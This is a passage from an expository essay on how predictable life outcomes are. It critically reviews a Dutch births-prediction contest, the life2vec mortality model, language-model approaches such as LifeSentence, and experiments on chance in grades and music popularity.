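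| Data and model | F1 | Precision | Recall | R² | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey, best model | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Survey, intentions only | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Survey, demographic benchmark | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Registers, best model | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Registers, demographic benchmark | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

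Out of 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model predicted that about 175 would. Of these, 96 did and 79 did not, and the model missed the other 54 who had a child. These results are moderate, but births were much easier to predict than any of the six Challenge outcomes, for which the best R² was 0.23.

Some of these successes required little forecasting, because most children born before about October 2021 had already been conceived when the data ended. The intentions variable has a category for people currently expecting a child. The best register model's recall was highest for parents whose child was born at the start of 2021, fell steeply over the next few months, and kept falling until the end of 2023.

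Sivak and colleagues report that the best F1 scores are three times those of the demographic benchmarks. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the benchmarks used a cut-off of 50% while several teams, including the winner on the registers, tuned their cut-offs to maximise F1. Few people have a 50% chance of a birth based on demographic facts alone, so the benchmarks predict a birth for almost nobody. Predicting a birth for everyone in the registers would give an F1 of 0.26, higher than the benchmark's 0.19. R² and AUC, which don't depend on a cut-off, improved too, but by less. On the registers, R² rose from 0.15 to 0.35 and AUC from 0.79 to 0.89. Rich data and a complex model improved on predictions from a few obvious facts by much more than they had in the Challenge.

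The intentions benchmark was harder to beat, and only 38% of the survey submissions did so. When the researchers retrained the best survey model without any questions about intentions, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Removing the same questions from a second model, which had used every available variable from 2017 to 2020, lowered its F1 from 0.71 to 0.54. At least with so few training cases, thousands of other answers could not make up for the loss of people's stated intentions.

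### Comparing the survey with the registers

The F1 scores of 0.76 for the survey of 987 people and 0.59 for the records on four million are not directly comparable, because F1 rises with the base rate. In the survey test group, 22% of people had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. If the best register model kept the same recall and the same rate of false alarms in a population where 22% had a child, its F1 would rise from 0.59 to about 0.65.

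The difference in base rates came from missing data. The organisers could count a birth reported before someone left the survey, but they could not confirm that a person who left early had no new child. People without births were therefore more likely to be missing from the sample.

Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. First, they used the registers to recover missing outcomes in the survey's training group, which raised the number of usable cases to 1,688 and lowered the base rate to 15%. The best survey model, retrained on these cases, scored 0.68. They then randomly removed some of the parents from the test group to bring its base rate to 15% as well, and the score fell to 0.63. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.69, so on F1 alone the survey's remaining lead could be due to chance.

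The researchers also compared the models on the same people, which is more informative. In predicting births for the survey's test group, the best register model had an average squared error of 0.12, against 0.09 for the survey model. The survey model also did better after the base rates were matched. It had the advantage of being trained on people from the same panel, while the register model was trained on the whole country. Even so, the register model's four million cases did not make up for its lack of questions about intentions.

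The two sources also worked slightly better together. Adding the register model's predicted probability to a version of the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, but a gain of that size is uncertain with such a small test group.

### Newer models and more cases

The winning team used gradient-boosted trees for both data sources. This established method builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For the registers, the team chose about 100 variables by hand and kept the software's default settings.

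Two other teams tried methods that could make more use of the order of events in a life. One team wrote each life as a sequence of coded events, much as the Danish model life2vec does. It trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on about 19 million of these sequences and then adapted it to predict births. The other team turned the records into short written biographies, called "books of life", and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model released in 2024. Both models scored 0.57, slightly below the boosted trees.

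Each biography given to the language model included a sentence with the probability that a boosted-tree model had already calculated for that person. According to the team, this sentence accounted for most of the language model's performance, and the language model did worse without it in the team's own tests. Satish, Hafner and colleagues report in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* that the language model still beat a simple demographic benchmark without the sentence. Computing limits restricted the team to about three pages of text per person, so the contest was a weak test of what language models can do with such records.

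A flaw in the records may also have helped some models. Statistics Netherlands sometimes infers that two people live together because they later have a child, so a few household records from 2020 may have contained information about births in early 2021. When the organisers removed the people whose records could be affected, the boosted trees' score fell to 0.58, the transformer's to 0.56 and the language model's to 0.54.

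To test whether more cases would help, Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. Trained on as few people as the survey had, it scored 0.50. Its score rose to 0.59 with the full four million, but the gains were marginal beyond about 100,000 people. The survey model's curve began to flatten at around 1,000 cases, but it ends at 1,688, so it doesn't show how much 50,000 respondents would add.

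The register curve is good evidence that a shortage of cases was not the main problem for that model with those 100 or so variables. The learning error could still be above zero, because a more flexible model, or one with many more features, might keep improving as cases are added. Combining the teams' models partially checks for this, and it didn't improve predictions for either data source. Together, the two results make a large learning error less likely for births than for the Challenge outcomes. They cannot show whether the learning error is large for grades or grit, whose signal may be spread over more features.

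### Simulating the part due to chance

A model that knew a couple's plans perfectly would still make mistakes, because one couple conceives in the first month and another, just as determined, takes three years. To estimate how much error this causes, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and intention determine everything except chance. The simulation works as follows:

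1. The researchers took 1,231 women from the survey and drew from them at random, with repeats, to create simulated people. Each has the age, partnership status and intention of a real woman in 2020.
2. A fixed rule determines who tries for a child. Everyone who has a partner and wants a child within three years starts trying at once and continues without a break. People without a partner never have a child.
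3. Each simulated person receives a random monthly chance of conceiving and a random age at which she becomes sterile. Stulp, Granholm and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the postponement in the age at first attempt to conceive*, describe a related model that draws on the same medical literature. In that model the monthly chance averages 25% at age 15, varies widely between couples, and declines steadily over the 12.5 years before sterility.
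4. For people who are trying, the program draws at random when they conceive and whether the pregnancy leads to a live birth. Stulp and colleagues put the share of pregnancies that end in a loss at around 15%, and the risk increases with age.
5. The program then gives some births to people who have a partner but do not want a child, to represent contraceptive failure. If such failures cause 1% of all births, it adds one for every 99 planned births. If they cause 17%, it adds 17 for every 83.
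6. The researchers fit a logistic regression on age, partnership and intention to part of the simulated population, and calculate its F1 on the rest.

The regression includes everything that affects the simulated outcome except the random draws, so its errors come almost entirely from chance. Its F1 therefore estimates the predictive ceiling. A random forest, which can learn more complicated patterns, gave almost the same result.

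Suppose two women of the same age start trying to conceive in January 2021, and each monthly draw gives one a 25% chance and the other a 5% chance. To give birth by the end of 2023, each has to conceive within about 27 months. The chance of 27 failures in a row is well below 1% for the first woman (0.75^27) and 25% for the second (0.95^27). If 15% of pregnancies end in a loss, the second woman's chance of having no child by then rises to about 31%, even ignoring the months that a lost pregnancy takes up. The regression cannot distinguish the two women, so it gives them the same prediction.

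| Births due to contraceptive failure | Survey ceiling (F1) | Precision at the survey ceiling | Recall at the survey ceiling | Register ceiling (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 17% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The published ranges, 0.86–0.94 for the survey and 0.88–0.96 for the registers, correspond to the last two rows. The assumption about contraceptive failure affects the ceiling more than the biology of conception and pregnancy does. In the survey version, the biology lowers the best possible F1 from 1 to 0.95, and a 17% share of failures lowers it by another 0.09. The failures reduce recall because nothing distinguishes the couples whose contraception fails from other couples who don't want a child, so a model misses nearly all of these births.

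Nobody knows what share of births is due to pure chance. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of those parents used no contraception or used it incorrectly. Contraceptive use varies with age, education and income, so some of these births are partly predictable. The researchers deliberately chose a cautious figure of 1%. Using 17% means treating every unplanned birth as pure chance.

### How much of the shortfall the simulation explains

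The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect F1. In the simulation, chance accounts for 0.06 of that gap if 1% of births come from contraceptive failure and 0.14 if 17% do, which is between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the gap. The best register model fell 0.41 short, and chance accounts for roughly a tenth to three tenths of that. These shares are approximate because F1 doesn't divide into parts as neatly as squared error does.

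Chance in reproduction therefore cannot by itself explain why the register models did no better. This conclusion is less secure for the survey, which had only 395 test cases. The confidence interval for the best survey model reaches 0.83, so it overlaps the interval for the lower ceiling, which starts at 0.81. But the score of 0.76 overstates the model's performance, and the corrected figures of 0.68 and 0.63 are further below the ceiling.

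The survey model's precision of 0.91 matches the precision at the ceiling, so it falls short only in recall. It missed 34% of the people who had a child, whereas the model at the ceiling misses between 2% and 17%.

The simulated ceiling is also for an easier task than the ones the teams faced. In the simulation, intentions are known, never change and always lead to action. The registers don't record intentions, so the true ceiling for the register task must be lower than 0.88–0.96, though nobody has estimated by how much. Even the best algorithm would need new features to reach the simulated ceiling.

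The real people in the survey did not behave like the simulated ones. Sivak and colleagues tested a rule that predicted a birth for everyone who said in 2020 that they hoped to have a child within three years. Its recall was 58%, so 42% of the people who had a child had not said they hoped to, though some of them had not answered the question. Its precision was 66%, so about a third of the people who said they hoped to have a child did not have one. Evidently, many plans had changed, depended on finding a partner, or were too vague for the questions to capture.

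The remaining gap could thus come from missing features, learning error or chance in other parts of life, and the simulation cannot separate them. In their short account of the contest, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, Sivak and Stulp (2026) suggest that the modest accuracy "may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". The simulation supports this for a limited part of the error in predicting one outcome. For the rest, the full paper has a better, more cautious explanation, which attributes the gap to imperfect data, imperfect methods and chance that the simulation left out.

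### Whether the ceiling is too high or too low

Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is probably too high, mainly because the simulated couples are more determined and more fertile than real ones. Real couples may delay, take breaks, disagree or give up after a year without success. Stulp and colleagues found that their own simulated couples conceived more easily than real couples in several studies of people trying for a first child. The simulation also draws fertility, age at sterility and the risk of pregnancy loss independently. If low fertility, early sterility and a high risk of pregnancy loss tend to occur in the same women, outcomes would vary more between people who look identical.

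The simulation also fixes everyone's partnership status in 2020, so nobody separates or meets a new partner. A fuller simulation of Dutch women born in 1974–1984, reported in *Examining the relationships between education, coresidential unions, and the fertility gap* (Granholm, Gauthier and Stulp, 2025), suggests that this matters. Increases in lifelong singlehood did most to widen the gap between the number of children women intended to have and the number they had, followed by separation and divorce. The births simulation also leaves out illness and job loss, which can also change people's plans.

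The ceiling may also be too low. The simulation treats differences in fertility between women of the same age as chance, although genes and exposure to pollution may explain some of them. In Yan and Rahal's terms, some of this uncertainty is epistemic, and medical data could reduce it. Sivak and colleagues accept this but doubt that such data will help much in practice, because prediction would need information about individual menstrual cycles and events inside cells that researchers are unlikely ever to have for a whole population. More reliable contraception would also raise the ceiling by making the outcome itself less random.

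The choice of cut-off has a much smaller effect. The researchers calculated the ceiling using a cut-off of 50%, but when probabilities are correct, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the highest achievable F1. For these ceilings, that is between 43% and 48%, so the published values may be slightly too low.

The assumption that plans never change seems the most doubtful, and it makes the ceiling too high. But lowering the ceiling to allow for a separation in 2022 would require knowing whether the separation was a chance event or whether researchers could have predicted it by asking better questions in 2020. Medical research doesn't show which, so the ceiling is best read as how accurately someone could predict births if reproduction were their only source of uncertainty.

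### Why few other outcomes have such a ceiling

The calculation was possible because doctors and demographers outside the contest had already measured the random steps that lead to a birth. They followed couples who were trying to conceive, counted the months it took and recorded pregnancy losses. Those figures don't come from the prediction models, so the ceiling can be set without assuming that the best model so far is close to the best possible one.

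No comparable simulated ceiling exists for school grades, job performance or arrests. Nobody has measured the monthly odds that an employee will get a difficult manager, or that a police patrol will pass at the moment someone breaks the law, and nobody has a complete list of the events that matter. For these outcomes, as for those in the Challenge, the best models' scores give only a lower bound on the ceiling.

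## Whether larger records and newer AI models predict better

If the best score so far is only a lower bound on how predictable life outcomes are, richer data or a better model could beat it. The best-known claim that this has already happened comes from a Danish study, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model called life2vec on the health and work records of millions of people. They contrast their results with those of the 160 Challenge teams and conclude that, with detailed enough data, "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Their university, DTU, went further in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), claiming that life2vec predicts "personality and time of death with high accuracy".

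In fact life2vec does not predict a time of death. It predicts whether someone will die within the next four years.

### How life2vec represents a life

The data cover 2008 to 2015. Each record becomes a short string of codes. A salary payment, for example, becomes codes for the industry, town, income level and type of job, along with the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. A hospital visit becomes codes for the diagnosis, urgency and type of patient. The vocabulary has 2,043 codes, including 100 income levels and about 700 diagnoses. The program sorts each person's strings by date and drops the earliest events if the sequence is too long.

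The model is a transformer, trained in two stages. In the first, the researchers trained it to fill in codes they had hidden and to detect sequences in which they had swapped events around. This taught the model which events tend to go together. The researchers did not specify that the 100 income levels had an order, but the model arranged them correctly. In the second stage, they trained it to predict who died in the four years after 1 January 2016.

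They limited this task to people aged 35 to 65, about 2.3 million in all, because deaths are very rare among younger people and common among older ones. The limit made the task harder, since age predicts death much less well within a 30-year band than across a whole population. They also included only people with at least 12 income records in 2015, counting pensions and student grants as well as salaries, so people without a regular recorded income are missing.

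### What "78 percent accurate" means

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was "more than 78 percent accurate". The figure comes from the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, which gives it as 0.788. It is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths that the model flagged and the share of survivors that it did not flag. Random guessing and predicting that everyone survives both score 50% on this measure, however rare deaths are.

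The supplement does not report what share of the people who died, or of those who survived, life2vec flagged, but both shares can be calculated from its other scores. A random guess flags half of the people, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision equals p, the share of people who died. Its F1 score is therefore p/(p + 0.5). The published F1 for random guessing is 0.132, so p is about 7.6%. At that rate, life2vec's balanced accuracy of 0.788 and F1 of 0.443 mean that it flagged about 69% of the people who died and 12% of those who survived. These shares also match the published correlation of 0.41 between predictions and outcomes.

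A base rate of 7.6% is too high for the whole population, since well under 1% of people in this age range die each year in a rich country. The supplement describes the 100,000 people used for testing as a "semi-random" subsample, so it may have contained extra deaths. The correction for people whose outcome was unknown, such as emigrants, may also have raised the figure. The table shows how the scores would change if the model flagged the same shares of deaths and survivors in a hypothetical population where 2% die.

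| Per 10,000 people | Test sample (7.6% die) | Population where 2% die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 760 | 200 |
| Deaths flagged | 530 | 140 |
| Survivors flagged | 1,090 | 1,160 |
| Share of flagged people who die | 33% | 11% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 87% | 88% |
| Ordinary accuracy of predicting that everyone survives | 92% | 98% |

Balanced accuracy is 79% in both populations, but a flag means something very different in each. In the second population, eight out of nine flagged people would still be alive four years later, so a flag is far from a reliable prediction of death. It can still be useful, because the flagged people's 11% risk of dying is more than five times the average, and a doctor might offer them a check-up.

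The model's raw scores also overstate the chance of dying. The researchers resampled the training cases so that about half were deaths, which helps a model learn from rare events but inflates its probabilities. They did not balance the test cases, and only a third of the people in the test sample with a score above 0.5 died.

Some deaths have no warning sign in the records. Savcisens and colleagues looked at the five deaths closest to the group the model rated safest. Two were accidents, and the others were a brain cancer, a cervical cancer and a heart attack. An accident in 2018 is close to pure chance for any model whose data end in 2015. The cancers may be different, because a scan or screening result might have revealed them, but the features included no such results.

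### Records or algorithm

The supplement lets readers separate the effect of the records from the effect of the transformer. The score in the next table is the area under the lift curve, a ranking measure much like AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Records used | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | Age and sex only | 0.650 |
| Logistic regression | All, as counts of events | 0.735 |
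| Simple neural network | All, as counts of events | 0.822 |
| Recurrent neural network | All, in sequence | 0.834 |
| life2vec | All, in sequence | 0.845 |
| life2vec | Health and partial work records | 0.837 |
| life2vec | Full work records, no health records | 0.809 |
| life2vec | Partial work records, no health records | 0.782 |

The partial work records leave out details such as industry and type of job. Without the health records, life2vec ranked people less accurately than the simple neural network that had all the records but only counted events. Removing the health records lowered life2vec's score by 0.036, while replacing life2vec with the recurrent network, an older design for sequences, lowered the score by only 0.011. The claim that life2vec beats its baselines by 11% is based on a comparison with this recurrent network on a different measure, on which life2vec scored 0.41 and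 the recurrent network 0.37. By the same calculation as before, the recurrent network identified slightly more of the people who died (71%) but flagged 16% of the survivors.

A flexible method did help up to a point. The simple neural network did far better than logistic regression on the same counts, so either the effects of different events combine in ways that a regression misses, or the regression was badly tuned. The baselines did not include gradient-boosted trees, which narrowly beat a similar transformer in the Dutch births contest. They also left out a regression on age, sex and a few serious diagnoses, which a doctor would probably suggest as a simple benchmark. The model predicts much better than age and sex alone, but how it compares with these stronger baselines is unknown.

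The test was also easier than forecasting. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues split people into training and test groups at random, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), so the model learned from deaths in the same four years for which it made predictions. Someone making a forecast at the start of 2016 would have had only earlier deaths to train the model on. Teams in the Challenge had the same advantage as the researchers.

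life2vec was less impressive for outcomes other than death. The model predicted how people answered ten questions about extraversion, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. Its agreement with the real answers was at most about 0.25 on any question, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It beat the recurrent network by a statistically significant margin on four of the ten. For emigration, its balanced accuracy was 73%, close to the result for death. But only about 3% of the test group emigrated, and the published scores imply that about one in 14 of the people the model flagged actually left.

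Life2vec is good evidence that work and hospital records contain a lot of information about early death. It is much weaker evidence against the Challenge's findings, because the two tasks differ in the outcome, the age of the people, the number of cases, the features and the prediction horizon. Cantrell and colleagues used one survey and one procedure and still found R² values from below zero to above 0.6, depending on the outcome, so success in predicting one outcome is little evidence that another can be predicted.

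Savcisens and colleagues describe the model as a research prototype, not a tool for judging individuals. Statistics Denmark, which holds the data, forbids anyone to use such a model for automated decisions about a person.

### Writing records as text

life2vec had to learn its private language of codes from nothing. A language model already knows a great deal about jobs, towns and illnesses, and researchers can use that knowledge if they write the records in ordinary words. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, developed the software that wrote the "books of life" for the Dutch births contest, by collecting the scattered register entries about each person.

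The authors argue that the usual format for data loses information. Most statistical models need a table with one row per person and one number per column. Suppose a young man lives with his parents in Amsterdam, moves alone to a northern town for six months and then returns to live with a partner who has never left the city. This history is easy to describe in words, but to put it in a single row, a researcher has to decide how many moves to allow, how to code each household and where to store the partner's own history. Each decision discards some detail, and nobody can recover the full history from the table.

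Verhagen and colleagues wrote more than 100 million of these books for four million people. They call the work a proof of concept and say there is limited evidence that it helps. They also note that administrative records contain nothing about how people feel and probably little about illegal behaviour. A better format cannot add this missing information. This limit mattered in the births contest, where the registers did not show whether people wanted children.

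### LifeSentence

The most favourable result for language models comes from Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey with data from 1984 to 2020, and kept the 65,606 people who had at least ten recorded events, about a fiftieth of the number in the life2vec data. They wrote each life as a list of events in plain words, with the age and year of each, and sorted the events into 20 types, such as starting a job, marrying, receiving a diagnosis and dying. They then fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, on 80% of the lives and tested it on the rest.

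The main task was to predict the next event and the age at which it would happen, given everything before it.

| Model | Event type correct | Type and age correct | Average error in age, if type correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 56.5% | 13.8% | 2.23 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |
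| Transformer without pretraining | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

Liu and colleagues claim a threefold improvement over the best baselines in predicting both the type of an event and the age at which it occurs. The improvement over boosted trees was 2.4-fold. In predicting the type of event alone, which is closer to what people usually mean by predicting a life, the language model led by 3.4 percentage points.

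Some of the large gain in timing may come from the baselines' use of regression, which predicts an average age. Suppose that among similar people the next event comes at age 20 for 60% and at 25 for 40%. The average is 22, which is wrong for everyone. A language model that picks the most likely answer predicts 20 and is right 60% of the time, without any more information about these people. The researchers also forced each age predicted by the neural baselines to be at least half a year after the previous event, which put them at a further disadvantage because many events, such as leaving school and starting an apprenticeship, fall in the same year. The language model's smaller average error suggests that its timing really was better, but these choices make it hard to say by how much.

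The comparison of algorithms is also hard to interpret because they received different information. LifeSentence received the names of occupations, diagnoses and school certificates. The neural baselines received only the type of each event, the ages, and the person's sex and year of birth. The boosted trees received counts of event types and the latest income and satisfaction scores, but not the names of jobs or illnesses. LifeSentence may have done better because it had already learned the meanings of those words, or because it had more features. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving the boosted trees the same details as codes.

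Many of the events were also easy to predict. The start of military service is almost always followed by its end. Where the survey had no record of early retirement, the researchers assigned retirement at the statutory age of 67, so a model could predict these retirements by learning that rule. Deaths were harder to predict. When the next event was a death, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the boosted trees, and when it missed, it nearly always predicted a diagnosis instead. The 29.8% measures recall, and precision can't be calculated without the number of deaths that LifeSentence predicted wrongly.

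It is less certain how well the model predicts over longer periods. Liu and colleagues had it generate the rest of each person's recorded life, an average of 23 years. The event types in the generated and real lives had an overlap of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure ignores when events happened and how often. A typical German life of the same period, with a job, a marriage, children, an illness and a pension, would presumably also overlap a good deal with most real ones, but the study didn't make that comparison. When the researchers named a future event and asked the model when it would happen, the average error was 4.2 years.

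Two limits matter for using such a model to make decisions. The model produces a single future without a reliable probability, and Liu and colleagues say this must change before anyone applies it to individuals. It also reproduced the income gap between men and women, and they could not tell how much of that it had learned from the survey and how much from stereotypes in its original training text.

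Mistral Small 3.1 dates from early 2025, and much stronger models exist now. But the survey's rules forbid researchers to send people's records to unauthorised third parties, so the team had to use a model it could download. Similar rules protect most government registers, so the strongest commercial models are hard to test on the data where they might help most. A stronger model could reduce the remaining learning error in these results, but the size of that error is unknown.

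### School grades against phone data

Having more data about a person does not necessarily make an outcome easier to predict. Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics*, a study of 521 students at a Danish technical university. Sune Lehmann, who later led the work on life2vec, was a co-author. Over two years, the researchers had collected data on the students' class attendance, phone use in lectures, time on campus, and calls, texts and meetings with one another. They also had questionnaire answers about personality, ambition and drinking, and government records of the students' earlier grades and their parents' education, income and wealth.

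The task was to sort students into the bottom 20%, the middle 60% and the top 20% by their university grades. Balanced accuracy here is the share of students sorted correctly in each group, averaged across the three groups. Guessing would score 33%, while predictions from the phone and questionnaire data scored 43% and predictions from the government records scored 58%. Combining the two sources did not significantly improve on the government records alone.

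The phone data also had the advantage of describing what students did at university while they were earning the grades, whereas all the government records dated from before they enrolled. A few old marks in mathematics and languages still predicted the grades better, probably because earlier grades measure nearly the same thing as later ones.

Even so, high school grades did not determine university grades. Of the students with middling grades in high school, 68.6% also had middling grades at university. The figure would be 60% by chance, because the middle group contains 60% of all students.

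The researchers also added the government records in order of age. Family background up to age 14 predicted university grades only slightly better than guessing. Middle school grades added about 10 percentage points, and high school grades about 10 more. Phone data might still add something in a larger or more varied group, since the study included only 521 students, all admitted to the same university. But the results do show that a few school grades can be more useful for prediction than a large volume of other measurements.

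### Which changes produced the gains

Adding **more people** to the training data helped least once there were enough. In the births contest, the best register model gained little beyond about 100,000 training cases. The published comparisons for life2vec all use the same population, so they don't show whether it needed millions of people. LifeSentence suggests that pretraining on ordinary text can make up for some of the missing cases, because a transformer trained from scratch on the same group did worse than logistic regression.

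Richer features helped when they were closely related to the outcome. Hospital records improved predictions of death, questions about wanting children improved predictions of births, and old grades improved predictions of new ones. Adding two years of phone data to the old grades did not detectably improve predictions. Using richer features is the change most likely to lower the irreducible error.

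**A shorter horizon** also helped, though these studies rarely tested it separately. life2vec identified a smaller share of deaths in each later year. For the Danish students, adding more recent grades from government records improved the predictions, but those grades probably also measured something more similar to the outcome, so the effect of recency can't be separated from the effect of similarity. The phone data were newer than any of the grades but predicted worse, so recency alone was not enough.

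**A better algorithm** usually brought a small gain over a competent flexible model. The ranking score was about 0.01 higher for life2vec than for a recurrent network, and LifeSentence beat boosted trees by 3.4 percentage points, some of which may be due to its extra features. The main exception is the timing of events in LifeSentence, and that comparison favoured the language model.

The evidence against a low limit on predictability is therefore strongest for outcomes that leave traces in the records before they happen, as many fatal illnesses do. An institution with good records may predict such outcomes much better than the Challenge's scores suggest. The evidence is weak for school grades and evictions predicted many years ahead. None of these studies repeated the Challenge's task with a larger sample, so they don't show how much of the Challenge's error came from having only about 2,000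 training families.

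## Where the unpredictability comes from

Researchers have looked more directly for the sources of prediction error by interviewing families whose children's outcomes the best model predicted wrongly, running the same process several times from the same starting point, and comparing identical twins.

### Interviews with the Challenge families

Lundberg and colleagues studied 40 Challenge families in three cities, holding 114 interviews with 73 people, mainly the young adults and their caregivers. They chose many of the young adults because their grades at 15 were far above or below what the most accurate Challenge model had predicted. They also chose some whose grades it had predicted well, to avoid misreading the experiences of the unusual cases. None of the families had been in the training data.

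Two researchers took part in each interview. The one who led it knew neither the predicted nor the real grades, so could not steer the conversation towards an explanation. The other knew the outcome and asked follow-up questions at the end.

The team identified three sources of irreducible error from these conversations. The table gives the cases they describe. The figures for Bella come from Salganik and Edin's (2024) slides, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*.

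| Name | Predicted grades (1–4) | Actual grades | What the family described | Why the model missed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died and her mother became depressed | It happened after age 9 |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent a term of online school in the basement, often playing video games | It happened after age 9 |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and relatives kept her life stable | The survey did not measure this support |
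| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, sometimes physically | The survey's answer options were too coarse |

Bella's parents had both finished high school, had steady jobs and married soon after she was born. After her father died unexpectedly, she effectively had no parent, and she eventually dropped out of school. Charles's grades fell only briefly, but the survey recorded them for that term. He usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but had moved to the basement. His grades recovered after his mother stopped him from working there. If the outcome had been his average grade over several years, the prediction error would probably have been much smaller.

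When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school, and an aunt later gave her mother a steady job. A survey could have asked about such help. But Lola's grades were only 0.71 points above the prediction, not far beyond the model's typical error of about 0.59, so her result hardly needs a special explanation.

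The model's prediction for Hennessey was much further off. At age 9, she chose the lowest of four options, "not very close," to describe how close she felt to her mother. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the model could not distinguish her from other children who gave the same answer.

These stories are plausible, but they cannot establish causes. The lead interviewer did not know how the child had done at school, but the families did, and people look for events that explain how things turned out. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) point out in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that people can make sense of an outcome afterwards even when nobody could have predicted it. Some children lose a parent and keep up their grades, so to estimate the effect of a parent's death, researchers would have to compare bereaved children with similar children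 whose parents lived.

Dramatic events may also explain less of the total error than one would expect from the stories. Suppose 3% of children lose a parent between ages 9 and 15, nobody could have predicted which ones, and each death lowers a child's grades by a full point. The deaths would add 0.03 × 0.97 × 1² = 0.029 to the average squared error. The best model's average squared error was about 0.35, so the deaths would account for only about 8% of it. Most of the error would have to come from other events or many smaller influences.

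The interviews are consistent with this. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

### Why thousands of features did not help

The details that seemed to matter differed from family to family. A wealthy family in another state mentored one boy through a programme for urban youth. Another boy was interested in fitness, and his landlord built him a gym in the basement. A survey that covered mentors, landlords and neighbours might lower the irreducible error, but each new question would be relevant to only a few families, so its effect would be hard for a model to learn.

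Suppose one child in 200 has a mentor like this. The Challenge had 1,165 training families with usable grades, so about six of them would include such a child. If grades vary by about 0.6 points around the prediction, the average for six children is uncertain by about 0.25 points (0.6 divided by the square root of six). A model could not distinguish a real benefit of that size from chance. With thousands of such features, some would correlate with grades in the training data by chance, and a model that used them would make worse predictions for new families.

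Expert knowledge could in principle replace some of the missing cases. If a theory identified the few facts that determine grades, a model could ignore the rest. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge about the life course. They expect better predictions when an earlier measurement of the same outcome contains most of the information needed, or when predicting only a very short time ahead, such as a day. The results for household income and for the Danish students' old grades fit the first exception. The researchers studied only the prediction of grades, so they describe their expectation of low predictability for other outcomes as speculation.

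### The same songs in eight worlds

No interview can reveal what Bella's grades would have been if her father had lived. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes the same difficulty in explaining the success of Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book, but a fan can still say it sold because it had what readers wanted, and the sales figures cannot disprove this. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times from the day of publication.

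Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this on a small scale with music. They built a website where 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time:

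1. They randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. A song's share of the downloads in this group served as the measure of its quality.
2. They randomly divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.
3. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads, so any differences between the worlds had to arise along the way.

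Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. In the second run, the website listed the songs in each world by popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds increased.

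Some differences between worlds would have appeared even if visitors had ignored one another. In the first run, each world had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. Salganik, Dodds and Watts therefore split the independent group at random 1,000 times into two halves, each about as large as a world, and measured how much the songs' download shares differed between the halves. The worlds differed from one another by significantly more than the halves did.

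The likely mechanism is cumulative advantage. A song gets a few extra downloads early on, partly by luck, and the higher count attracts more listeners, who raise it further. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity rankings, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Salganik and Watts also repeated the original design with 2,930 mostly older people and found similar results.

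Before the launch, no fact about the songs or the audience could have helped a forecaster tell the eight worlds apart. Their differences are therefore irreducible for any task that uses only information available at launch. Random assignment shows this, so the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone having failed to build a good model. A forecaster who could see the first hundred downloads in each world would probably do much better, but that is a different task because it uses information from after the launch.

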